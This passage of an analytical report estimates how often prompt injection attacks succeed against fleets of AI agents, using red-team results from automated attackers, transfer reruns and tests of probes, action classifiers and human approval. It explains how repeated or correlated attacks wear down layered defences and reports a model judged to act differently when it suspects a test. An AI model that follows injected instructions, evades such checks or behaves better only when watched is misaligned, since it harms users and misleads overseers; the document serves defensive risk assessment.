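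The test without safeguards gives some idea of how similar the attempts were. Its 29 successes fell in only 10 scenarios, whereas 29 independent successes would have been spread over about 26. Even if the successes were divided as evenly as possible among those 10 scenarios, the variance in the count per scenario would be about 2.7 times what independent attempts would produce. Survey researchers call this ratio the design effect and divide the sample size by it. By that method, the 1,100 attempts were equivalent to no more than about 400 independent ones, and the bound per attempt rises to at least 0.75%. This assumes that successes would cluster in the same way with safeguards on, which cannot be confirmed from a test that had none.

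A company running its own test would therefore learn more from new scenarios than from more attempts at old ones. A thousand scenarios with one attempt each would support a bound of 0.3% without assuming anything about how results cluster within scenarios.

### The number of trials a target requires

To find how many independent attempts with no successes would support a given target, the company can rearrange the rule of three and divide 3 by the target.

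| Loss and exposure | Target per attempt | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, 10,000 instances, 1 document in 10,000 hostile | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.45 million |
| Weakest-link, 1,000 instances, 1 in 10,000 hostile | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 545,000 |
| Weakest-link, 1,000 instances, 1 in 1,000,000 hostile | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,450 |
| Additive, 1,000 instances, 1 in 10,000 hostile, ten lost mailboxes count as serious | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 1,300 |

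The main example needs 545,000 clean attempts, about twice as many as the Arena's participants made against all 13 models. An automated attacker could generate that many texts, but most would probably be variations on a few ideas, so the bunching problem would return on a larger scale.

An agent must also be far better than the target to be likely to pass such a test. An agent whose true rate is exactly 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ would average about three successful attacks in 545,000 attempts, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 30 times better than the target. If one attack succeeds, the company can continue the test, but it needs about 860,000 attempts in total with no second success.

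Waiting for evidence from real use takes even longer. At 1,825 hostile exposures a year, the company would need about 300 years without a breach. Three hundred similar companies could reach the same number of exposures in one year, so a developer with many customers might collect the evidence, but many of those exposures would be near-copies that test the same thing. Models also change too fast for this. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor, Fable 5.2, ten weeks later. A clean record for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

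A company that relies on its own record must also be able to tell when an attack has succeeded. The Arena's participants produced thousands of attacks in which the agent did the harm and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The company therefore has to check what its agents did before it can conclude that a year without reported breaches had none.

### Attackers who improve after the test

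The rule of three assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. This is a poor assumption for an attacker, who can discard whatever failed in the test and look for something that works. It is reasonable for a machine part that wears out in much the same way in the laboratory and in use.

A test in which no attack succeeds can be badly misleading. Shade had no success against Claude Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface when the model used extended thinking, meaning that it reasoned at length before acting. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade. Anthropic reports that this version succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts against the same model, also with extended thinking, and broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The percentages suggest that the original test used 14 scenarios. At 200 attempts each, that would make 2,800 attempts without a success and put an upper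 bound of about 0.1% on the success rate. The stronger attacker's rate was more than 250 times that bound. In coding, a stronger Shade raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 91%.

The first bound was calculated correctly, but it described the old attacker, and a different attacker has a different success rate. More attempts by the old attacker would have lowered the bound without making it more relevant to the new attacker. Confidence in a clean result should therefore depend at least as much on the attackers' skill and effort as on the number of attempts.

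Test results can also overstate the danger, because both versions of Shade practised on the test scenarios, which most real attackers cannot do. But a small number of capable attackers can make a breach likely. If only 18 of the company's 1,825 hostile exposures come from people as effective as the stronger Shade was against Opus 4.6 (17.8% per attempt), and the rest never succeed, the average success rate is below 0.2%. The chance of at least one breach is still about 97%.

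A model may also notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural audits, reviewers judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits did not measure prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changes behaviour. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks will succeed more often in real use than the published rate, and a larger test of the same kind would not correct the error.

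### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a program meets aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They found that if testers have no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

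The same reasoning works for attempts on an agent. Suppose that before the test every success rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n clean, independent attempts, the chance that the next m attempts all fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The browser test had 1,100 clean attempts, and the company expects 1,825 hostile exposures in a year. The formula gives a 38% chance of getting through the year without a breach, and so a 62% chance of at least one. Reducing that to the tolerated 1% would take about 181,000 clean attempts. The rule of three gives a higher figure, 545,000, because it requires 95% confidence that the success rate is below the target, while the formula averages over all the success rates that remain possible. Both figures are far larger than the number of attempts in any test that Anthropic has published for Fable 5.1.

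Before testing a model, a company may already know that the developer trained it carefully and that earlier versions did well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts, but they concluded that neither the track record of similar programs, the quality of the development process nor mathematical proof could close so large a gap. Someone who begins almost certain that a system is reliable enough will still be almost certain after a modest test with no failures, but mainly because of that initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini were arguing about what people can know, so a particular system could still be that reliable.

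Their calculation also requires the test to resemble real use. Developers can partly achieve this by building tests from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated traffic from OpenAI staff to its coding agent, Codex. The company could similarly plant test injections among copies of its own invoices and emails. This would make the documents and tasks realistic, but the company would still have to guess what future attackers will write.

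Testing agents can support a target of about one success in a thousand attempts against a specified attacker, and perhaps one in ten thousand with a large effort, but not one in 182,000. If the company keeps its weakest-link loss, most of the remaining protection has to come from measures other than the model's tested robustness. If it can limit each instance to exposing one mailbox, it would need about 1,300 attempts with no successes to support its target of 0.23%, only slightly more attempts than Anthropic made when testing in the browser.

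## Correct for copies that fail together

The targets so far are based on the assumption that hostile exposures are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, an agent that resists an attacker in one kind of task tends to keep resisting in that kind of task. An email that fools one copy also tends to fool others, because the copies share weaknesses. This pattern, called common failure, loosens the target for weakest-link losses and tightens it for additive losses.

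### How far real attempts are from independent

Anthropic's coding tests from September 2026 allow a direct check. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Claude models working as coding agents. No probes inspected what the models' tools returned. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it could not improve with practice during the test.

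Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, or about 214 of 8,000. If each attempt had independently had a 2.68% chance of success, a scenario would have survived all 200 attempts only 0.4% of the time, and Shade should have broken practically all 40 scenarios, but it broke 27. Results for the other models show the same gap.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
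|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% | 40 | 31 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% | 40 | 29 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.30% | 18 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% | 10 | 4 |

The likely explanation is that success rates differ between scenarios. If Shade had no chance in 13 scenarios and succeeded in 4% of attempts in the other 27, the results would match Opus 5's almost exactly.

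Some of the difference may be because the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. But no other model answered requests sent to Sonnet 5, and Shade still broke far fewer of Sonnet 5's scenarios than expected under independence.

### A model of uneven success rates

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe uneven success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). A small a means that many success rates lie close to zero. If success rates across scenarios follow this curve, the chance that a randomly chosen scenario survives N attempts is

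b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones have failed. The factors get closer to 1 because a scenario in which many attempts have failed is probably a hard one.

For Opus 5, a ≈ 0.42 and b ≈ 15.4 match the average success rate of 2.68% and the 13-in-40 chance of surviving 200 attempts. With these values, about one scenario in five has a success rate below 0.1%, and about one in 17 has a rate above 10%. After 200 failed attempts in the same scenario, the next attempt has only a 0.2% chance of succeeding.

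When N is large, the unbroken share falls roughly as N^(−a). Ten times as many attempts would leave about 38% of the previously unbroken scenarios still unbroken, whereas with equal rates they would leave none. Feng and colleagues warn that this shortcut is inaccurate when N is small or b is large. For Opus 5 it gives an impossible unbroken share of 119% after ten attempts. Their correction replaces N with N + b + (a − 1)/2, which here makes the unbroken share

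(15.1 / (N + 15.1))^0.42

and gives a sensible 81% after ten attempts.

Whether this helps a company depends on how varied its agents' work is. If each hostile document reaches a randomly chosen kind of task, the differences average out, and the formula for independent attempts still works with the average rate. If all 1,000 agents do the same job, the company has in effect drawn a single scenario. At Opus 5's average rate against Shade, it would then have about a 13% chance of getting through 1,825 different attacks without a breach, compared with practically zero under the independence formula. The company would have to test that job to find out whether it is one that resists the attacks.

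The fit is also rough. It sets two parameters from two figures, so it would match both exactly even if the Beta curve were wrong. With only 40 scenarios, the 95% interval for the share unbroken after 200 attempts runs from about 19% to 49%. If the average rate stays at 2.68%, a could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The forecast share unbroken after 10,000 attempts then ranges from 1% to 21%.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

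Feng and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content it should refuse. They used 159 harmful requests, three automated attackers and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

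A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It wrongly treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. A company makes the same mistake if it assigns zero risk to every scenario in which no manipulation succeeded during its test.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attackers can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker that made random changes to the text was less successful than a trained attacker on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test with one attempt per scenario could therefore lead a company to prepare for the wrong attacker.

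Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, success rates follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely low rates than a Beta distribution, so attacks succeed sooner on the hardest prompts. The exponent then grows slowly with N rather than staying constant.

Biroli tested this on small open models with 400 harmful prompts, fitting the curve to at most 100 variants of each prompt and then trying 10,000 variants. On two Qwen models, the log-normal model's predicted share of unbroken prompts was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and nearly 2 on the other. The labels were unreliable, since on one of the models human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks that the main automated judge flagged. Biroli repeated the comparison with a second judge,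 whose flags the reviewers accepted 79% of the time, and the log-normal model still did better.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts far beyond the test. The table compares forecasts for Opus 5, with both curves fitted to the same two figures.

| Attempts per scenario | Unbroken, equal rates | Unbroken, Beta | Unbroken, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
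| 1,000 | practically 0 | 17% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 6% | 0.5% |

The two curves are close up to 200 attempts, but after 10,000 the Beta forecast is about 12 times as high. More attempts in the same 40 scenarios would help distinguish them only up to a point. Biroli notes that once an attacker has broken nearly every prompt in a test set, the rest of the curve describes the single hardest prompt rather than the model. Until someone runs such a test on agents, a company that must extrapolate should use the log-normal forecast, because it assumes less protection.

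### Forecasting the worst texts

A fleet may receive far more hostile texts than its owner can test, and a few may work much better than any the owner tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst ones will be. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the share of a model's responses to it that show the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that look harmless after one try have a small but nonzero probability, often below 1%.

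A query with elicitation probability p has a score of −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to a larger n. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

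They also calculate an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for at least one success, but with a separate rate for each text. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even if no single query has a high elicitation probability. A company that looks only for texts that reliably fool its agents could therefore miss much of the risk.

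To use the method, a company would run each test injection many times and record how often it works, which is expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed output, which is hard to do for an agent that takes several steps. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query, and 75% of their forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

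A tenfold error is also large when setting a target, because a company that believed its yearly risk was 1% could have a risk of nearly 10%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that texts in real use come from the same source as the test texts, and that attackers do not adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the rest. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. This makes the forecast easier than predicting the risk from a new kind of attack.

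Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, with much less evidence about prompt injection. Success rates also varied in the repeated attacks on agents in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, but five tasks on a 2024 model cannot show which curve describes that variation.

### When many copies read the same text

Shade generated a new attack for each attempt. An attacker who emails a company is more likely to write one message and send it to everyone, so the company needs to know how often a message that fools one copy will also fool another.

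The best evidence so far comes from Dziemian and colleagues. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, they took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all the models, including those the attacks had originally worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more robust, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. New attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so an attack that has worked on one copy of that model is about a hundred times as likely as an untried one to work on another.

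Statisticians would express this as a correlation. Let p be the success rate of an untried text, and r the chance that a text that has fooled one copy will fool another. The correlation between the outcomes for two copies that read the same text is

(r − p) / (1 − p)

It is 0 if the copies are independent and 1 if they always behave alike. With p = 0.5% and r = 50%, it is about 0.5.

Outcomes are much more strongly correlated between copies that receive the same attack text than between copies that share only a scenario. Under the Beta fit for Opus 5, one successful attack in a scenario raises the success probability of the next, differently worded attack in that scenario from 2.7% to only 8.5%.

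The rerun rate for a real fleet could be lower. Dziemian and colleagues repeated each attack in exactly the same conversation, while 1,000 employees have different inboxes and ask for different things. The figure for Opus 4.5 also comes from only 44 attacks. However, CAISI found that attacks its testers had developed for agents doing office work also succeeded in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments. Different surroundings may therefore do less to keep copies from failing together than a company would hope.

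Suppose that 1% of hostile texts can manipulate a model, and that each of these succeeds on half the copies that read it, so the average success rate per attempt is 0.5%. An attacker sends one text to 1,000 copies. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be 99%. With common failure it is only 1%, because the other 99% of texts don't work on any copy.

The expected number of compromised copies is five whether the copies fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the attacker compromises about five almost every time, but if they fail together, the attacker usually compromises none and occasionally compromises about 500.

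In general, if a share q of texts work, each succeeding on a share r of copies, and k copies read the text, the chance of a breach is

q × (1 − (1 − r)^k)

When r is one half, seven copies bring the chance of a breach to 99% of its maximum, q. Each further copy makes a breach larger but hardly more likely. A thousand copies give the attacker about the same chance of a breach as two independent copies would.

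Biroli's experiments showed a similar limit for jailbreaks. They varied the number of versions of a prompt separately from the number of answers to each version, which is like varying the number of texts separately from the number of copies that read them. At first, another answer to the same version helped the attacker as much as a new version did. Further answers helped less after a certain number, which ranged from about 2 for Llama-3.1-8B to 15 for Gemma-2-9B.

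Dividing texts into those that work on half the copies and those that never work is too simple, since some texts will work on one copy in a thousand. A Beta distribution with the same average and the same rerun rate includes such texts. Under this distribution, the chance of a breach is 3.7% for 1,000 copies and 4.8% for 10,000, so ten times as many copies raise the risk from the same text by only about a third.

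### Count distinct attacks

If extra copies add so little, the number of distinct attacks matters more for the chance of a breach than the number of copies. Call the number of distinct attacks in a year m. When enough copies read each one, the condition for a weakest-link loss becomes

q ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/m) ≈ ε/m

The tolerated risk ε is still 1% a year, but m replaces the number of hostile exposures, and q is the share of attacks that work at all.

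Suppose that the 1,825 hostile exposures in the running example come from 50 distinct attacks, each of which reaches about 36 copies. Then at most about one in 5,000 attacks (2 × 10⁻⁴) can work if the company is to meet its goal. If each attack that works succeeds on half the copies it reaches, the average success rate per attempt can be as high as 10⁻⁴, about 18 times the earlier target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. If success rates instead follow the Beta distribution, which spreads them more gradually, the target is about half as high, at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

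The next table shows how the target changes as the fleet grows, again assuming that an attack that works succeeds on half the copies.

| Fleet and attacks in a year | Highest average success rate per attempt | Copies compromised in a typical breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instances, 1,825 distinct attacks | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 1,000 instances, 50 distinct attacks | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 |
| 10,000 instances, 18,250 distinct attacks | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
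| 10,000 instances, 500 distinct attacks | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 18 |
| 10,000 instances, 50 distinct attacks | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 180 |

A company that grows tenfold can keep its target if attackers send the same 50 messages to more inboxes, but the target has to fall to a tenth if the company's size attracts ten times as many attackers who devise their own attacks.

For additive losses, copies failing together makes a large total more likely. When attempts were independent and 0.1% of them succeeded, the company had only a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing ten or more mailboxes in a year. If the same 0.1% average comes instead from 50 attacks that each have a 0.2% chance of working, and each one that works takes about 18 mailboxes, that chance rises to nearly 10%. To bring it down to 1%, the company needs an average success rate of about 10⁻⁴, the same as for a weakest-link loss. Giving each agent its own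 mailbox still limits how much one attack can take, but it no longer allows a much looser target.

The new target also changes the testing required. To support an average rate of 10⁻⁴ by the rule of three, the company needs to try about 30,000 distinct attacks once each, with no successes. That is far fewer than 545,000 but more than 16 times as many as Gray Swan's benchmark contains. If attacks are scarce and runs are easy to repeat, the company can try about 15,000 attacks seven times each, which would catch nearly all of those that work on half the copies.

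The number of distinct attacks is partly a matter of judgement. Most injections on the public web come from 54 templates, so 50 distinct attacks a year may be a reasonable estimate for agents that meet only mass-produced attacks. That estimate is too low for a company whose attackers write individual messages to its staff.

Different wording doesn't make two attacks independent either. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the Arena's successful attacks by similarity and found one group of 63 near-identical texts, all from a single participant, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that counts each variant separately when setting its target will safely end up with a stricter one than it needs, but counting them separately in a test is unsafe because 30,000 versions of a few templates provide much less evidence than 30,000 different attacks.

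### Does it help to mix models?

A company could divide its agents among models from different developers so that a single attack is less likely to compromise all of them. This helps only if the models are vulnerable to different attacks and are about equally robust.

The Arena's reruns suggest that attacks that beat the strongest models often work on the others too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries, depending on the model they were rerun against. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 between 1% and 5% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

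For a weakest-link loss, mixing models cannot make a breach less likely than using the most robust model alone. Any text that manipulates that model still causes a breach, and so does any text that manipulates one of the others.

Suppose that 1% of texts work on model A and 3% on model B, and that 60% of the texts that work on A also work on B. A company that uses both models has a 3.4% chance of a breach from each widely sent text, compared with 1% if it uses only A. If it splits 1,000 agents equally between the models, and a text that works on a model succeeds on half of that model's copies, it expects to lose ten agents per text instead of five. But the chance of losing about 500 at once falls from 1% to 0.6%.

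Mixing makes more sense for a company that could cope with losing a quarter of its agents but not half. If both models had a rate of 1% and only 5% of the texts that manipulated one also manipulated the other, the chance of losing about 500 agents at once would fall to 0.05%, although the chance of some breach would nearly double. The company would need evidence that transfer is this low in both directions, because a low rate in one direction may only mean that one model is much weaker, as it probably does for Qwen3 VL and Opus 4.5.

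### When an older model answers

A company that chooses a single model can still end up with a mixed fleet, because an older model may answer when filters block a request. In the coding tests without probes, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on them succeeded.

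Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade produced the same pattern. Attacks succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall. Every success came through the older model, Opus 4.8, which served about 64% of requests, so nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it must have worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

These zeros do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The filters determined which requests each model answered, so the two models faced different requests. The requests that passed the filters may have contained weaker attacks or come from harder scenarios.

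The older model is sometimes about as robust as the newer one. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8, the older model, and in four of the 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1. The benchmark's attacks had originally beaten other models, while Shade had practised on earlier Claude models, which may explain why Opus 4.8 did so much worse against Shade.

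A company has to repeat this check after each release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and reported that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in its system card. That result does not show how often a given company's documents will cause a request to be sent to an older model, or how well that model will resist prompt injection.

The company should therefore record which model answers each request and include the older model in its target. With 50 distinct attacks a year, it can accept an average success rate of at most about 10⁻⁴. If attacks on the older model succeed 9.77% of the time, as Shade's did, that model can receive no more than about one in 1,000 hostile exposures, even if the newer model never fails.

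## Add layers of defence and check whether they fail together

A model that attackers manipulate in only 0.1% of attempts still fails about 180 times as often as the running example's target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ allows. Even if the year's hostile texts come from just 50 distinct attacks, its failure rate is about ten times too high. A company can try to close the gap by adding other defences around the model, so that an attack does harm only if it gets past all of them. How much this helps depends largely on whether the attacks that beat one defence also beat the others.

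### What each layer catches and misses

An attack hidden in an email may have to get past as many as four layers of defence: a filter on incoming content, the model's own resistance, a check on the action the agent proposes, and a person who has to approve that action.

A prompt injection probe is a filter that checks what a tool returns before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that scans web pages, files and command output. When content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning that the model should keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can carry on, but the probe protects the user only if the model follows the warning.

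Filters that block content interfere more with harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested defences against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With a separate safety classifier, 26% of harmless test prompts went unanswered, compared with 8% with no defence. These prompts were harmless counterparts of harmful requests, so ordinary office email would probably cause fewer refusals. Another detector, which uses the model's internal activity, distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well in ordinary tests but blocked only 30 of 800 prompts optimised by an automated attacker.

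The model itself has the most information, including the user's request, the document and its own reasoning. This lets it detect when the document contains instructions to do something the user never wanted. But the model also reads the hostile text, which can distort its judgement. An over-cautious model also makes mistakes, such as ignoring a customer's legitimate request because it arrived by email.

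The next layer is a second language model (the classifier) that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It is part of auto mode, a setting that replaces the user's approval with automated checks. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out tool results so that hostile text in them cannot fool the classifier directly, and it leaves out the agent's other text so that a manipulated agent cannot argue for its action. As a result, the classifier cannot tell where the agent got a detail such as the name of a job to cancel.

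The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower review of everything the filter blocks cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%, mostly because the classifier treated something the user had said as permission. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and the classifier did not check 36.8% of actions.

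Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large fleet. If each of the 50,000 documents the company's agents read in a day leads to one checked action, the classifier will block about 200 harmless actions a day, while only five of the documents are hostile. Anthropic reduces the disruption by sending each refusal back to the agent, which can usually find another way to do the task.

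Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which human approval did badly. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic supplies the classifier, so it has an interest in this result, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own files. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which suggests that many hardly read them. They are more critical of whole plans and reject 39% of them.

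Approval also takes time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* points out that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If people spent ten seconds on each of 50,000 actions a day, the company would need about 17 full-time staff for approvals alone. It makes more sense to ask for approval only for a few consequential actions, such as large payments, and to show the reviewer the whole plan.

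### If the layers fail independently

Call the model's attack success rate p₀. A further layer's bypass rate, b, is the share of attacks reaching it that get through. If the layers fail independently, their bypass rates multiply, so L further layers with the same bypass rate reduce the overall success rate to

p₀ × b^L

For a weakest-link loss, this must be no higher than ε/N, the tolerated risk divided by the number of hostile exposures. Solving for L gives

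L ≥ log(p₀N/ε) / log(1/b)

The target falls in proportion to 1/N, but the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Suppose each layer cuts successful attacks to a fifth, so b is 20%. In the running example, p₀N/ε is about 180 and the formula gives 3.2, so the company needs four layers. It needs five with ten times as many instances, and seven with a hundred times as many. Each tenfold increase in instances adds one or two layers.

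False alarms add up across layers. Four layers that each block 0.4% of harmless actions would together block about 1.6%, or 800 a day in the example. If the layers are independent, false alarms grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while the chance that an attack gets past all of them falls exponentially.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument for auto mode in its September system card. The probe inspects incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions, so an attack would have to defeat both "independently". But having to defeat both does not make their failures statistically independent, because the attacks that get past the probe could be the same ones that lead to harmless-looking actions.

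### What probes added in tests

Anthropic's September tests measured attack success with and without probes. All the results in this table are for models using extended thinking.

| Setting and attacker | Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Reduction | Scenarios broken, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 0.39% | 6.9-fold | 27, 11 of 40 |
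| Coding, Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 4.5-fold | 31, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 18.21% | 5.0-fold | 40, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 4.4-fold | 38, 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 15.76% | 1.2-fold | 36, 35 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Shade | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 0.07% | None | 2, 2 of 14 |

A fivefold reduction from one layer is therefore realistic in some settings. But the probes helped Sonnet 5 very little, although it was the most robust of these models against the stronger attacker, and they made no measurable difference to Fable 5.1 in a graphical interface. Fable 5.1 had two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts with the probes and two in 2,800 without them, which is too few to distinguish a useless probe from one that halves the success rate.

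One possible explanation is that the attacks subtle enough to beat a robust model are also the hardest for a probe to recognise. The evidence is mixed, since Fable 5 was almost as easy to manipulate as Opus 5 but its probes achieved only a 2.5-fold reduction. Still, a company should not assume that a fivefold reduction measured on a model that often fails will hold for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

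Probes and the action classifier did better together. In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode cut the success rate of attacks against Fable 5 from 6.04% to 0.09%, about 67-fold. Two independent layers would each need to cut it about eightfold to match this. However, the testers did not adapt their attacks to auto mode.

A test in which no attack succeeds may also provide little evidence about the layers. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,000 attempts, so the layers had almost no successful attacks to stop. The test was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated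 review, a 3.3-fold reduction.

### How repeated attempts wear down a layer

The probes made the stronger Shade's attempts against Opus 5 five times less likely to succeed, but it still broke every scenario. At the average success rates, the probes would only raise the number of attempts Shade needs per success from 1.1 to 5.5, and it had 200. To leave even half the scenarios unbroken after 200 independent attempts, the success rate would have to be about 0.35%. The probes brought Opus 5 close to that rate against the original Shade, and the number of broken scenarios fell by more than half.

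The same thing happens across a fleet that faces 1,825 hostile exposures a year. Reducing the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.02% lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 84% to 31%. Reducing it from 2.68% to 0.39% is a larger relative reduction, but a breach remains practically certain.

When many copies read the same text, a layer's effect also depends on whether it treats them all alike. Suppose a text reaches 36 copies and would manipulate half of them. A filter that recognises 80% of such texts, and blocks them for every copy, cuts the chance of a breach by 80%. A check that instead stops each manipulated copy with an 80% chance, independently of the others, cuts the success rate per copy from 50% to 10%. The chance that at least one of the 36 copies does harm is still 98%, unless the first blocked action raises an alarm that protects the rest.

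Both of these layers have a 20% bypass rate. If the company faces 50 distinct attacks a year, two layers of the consistent kind would meet its target, but two that fail at random would leave it with a yearly risk of about 5%.

### Why separate defences fail together

Software engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the majority decide each result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, then ran each version on the same million test cases.

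Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those, eight programs failed.

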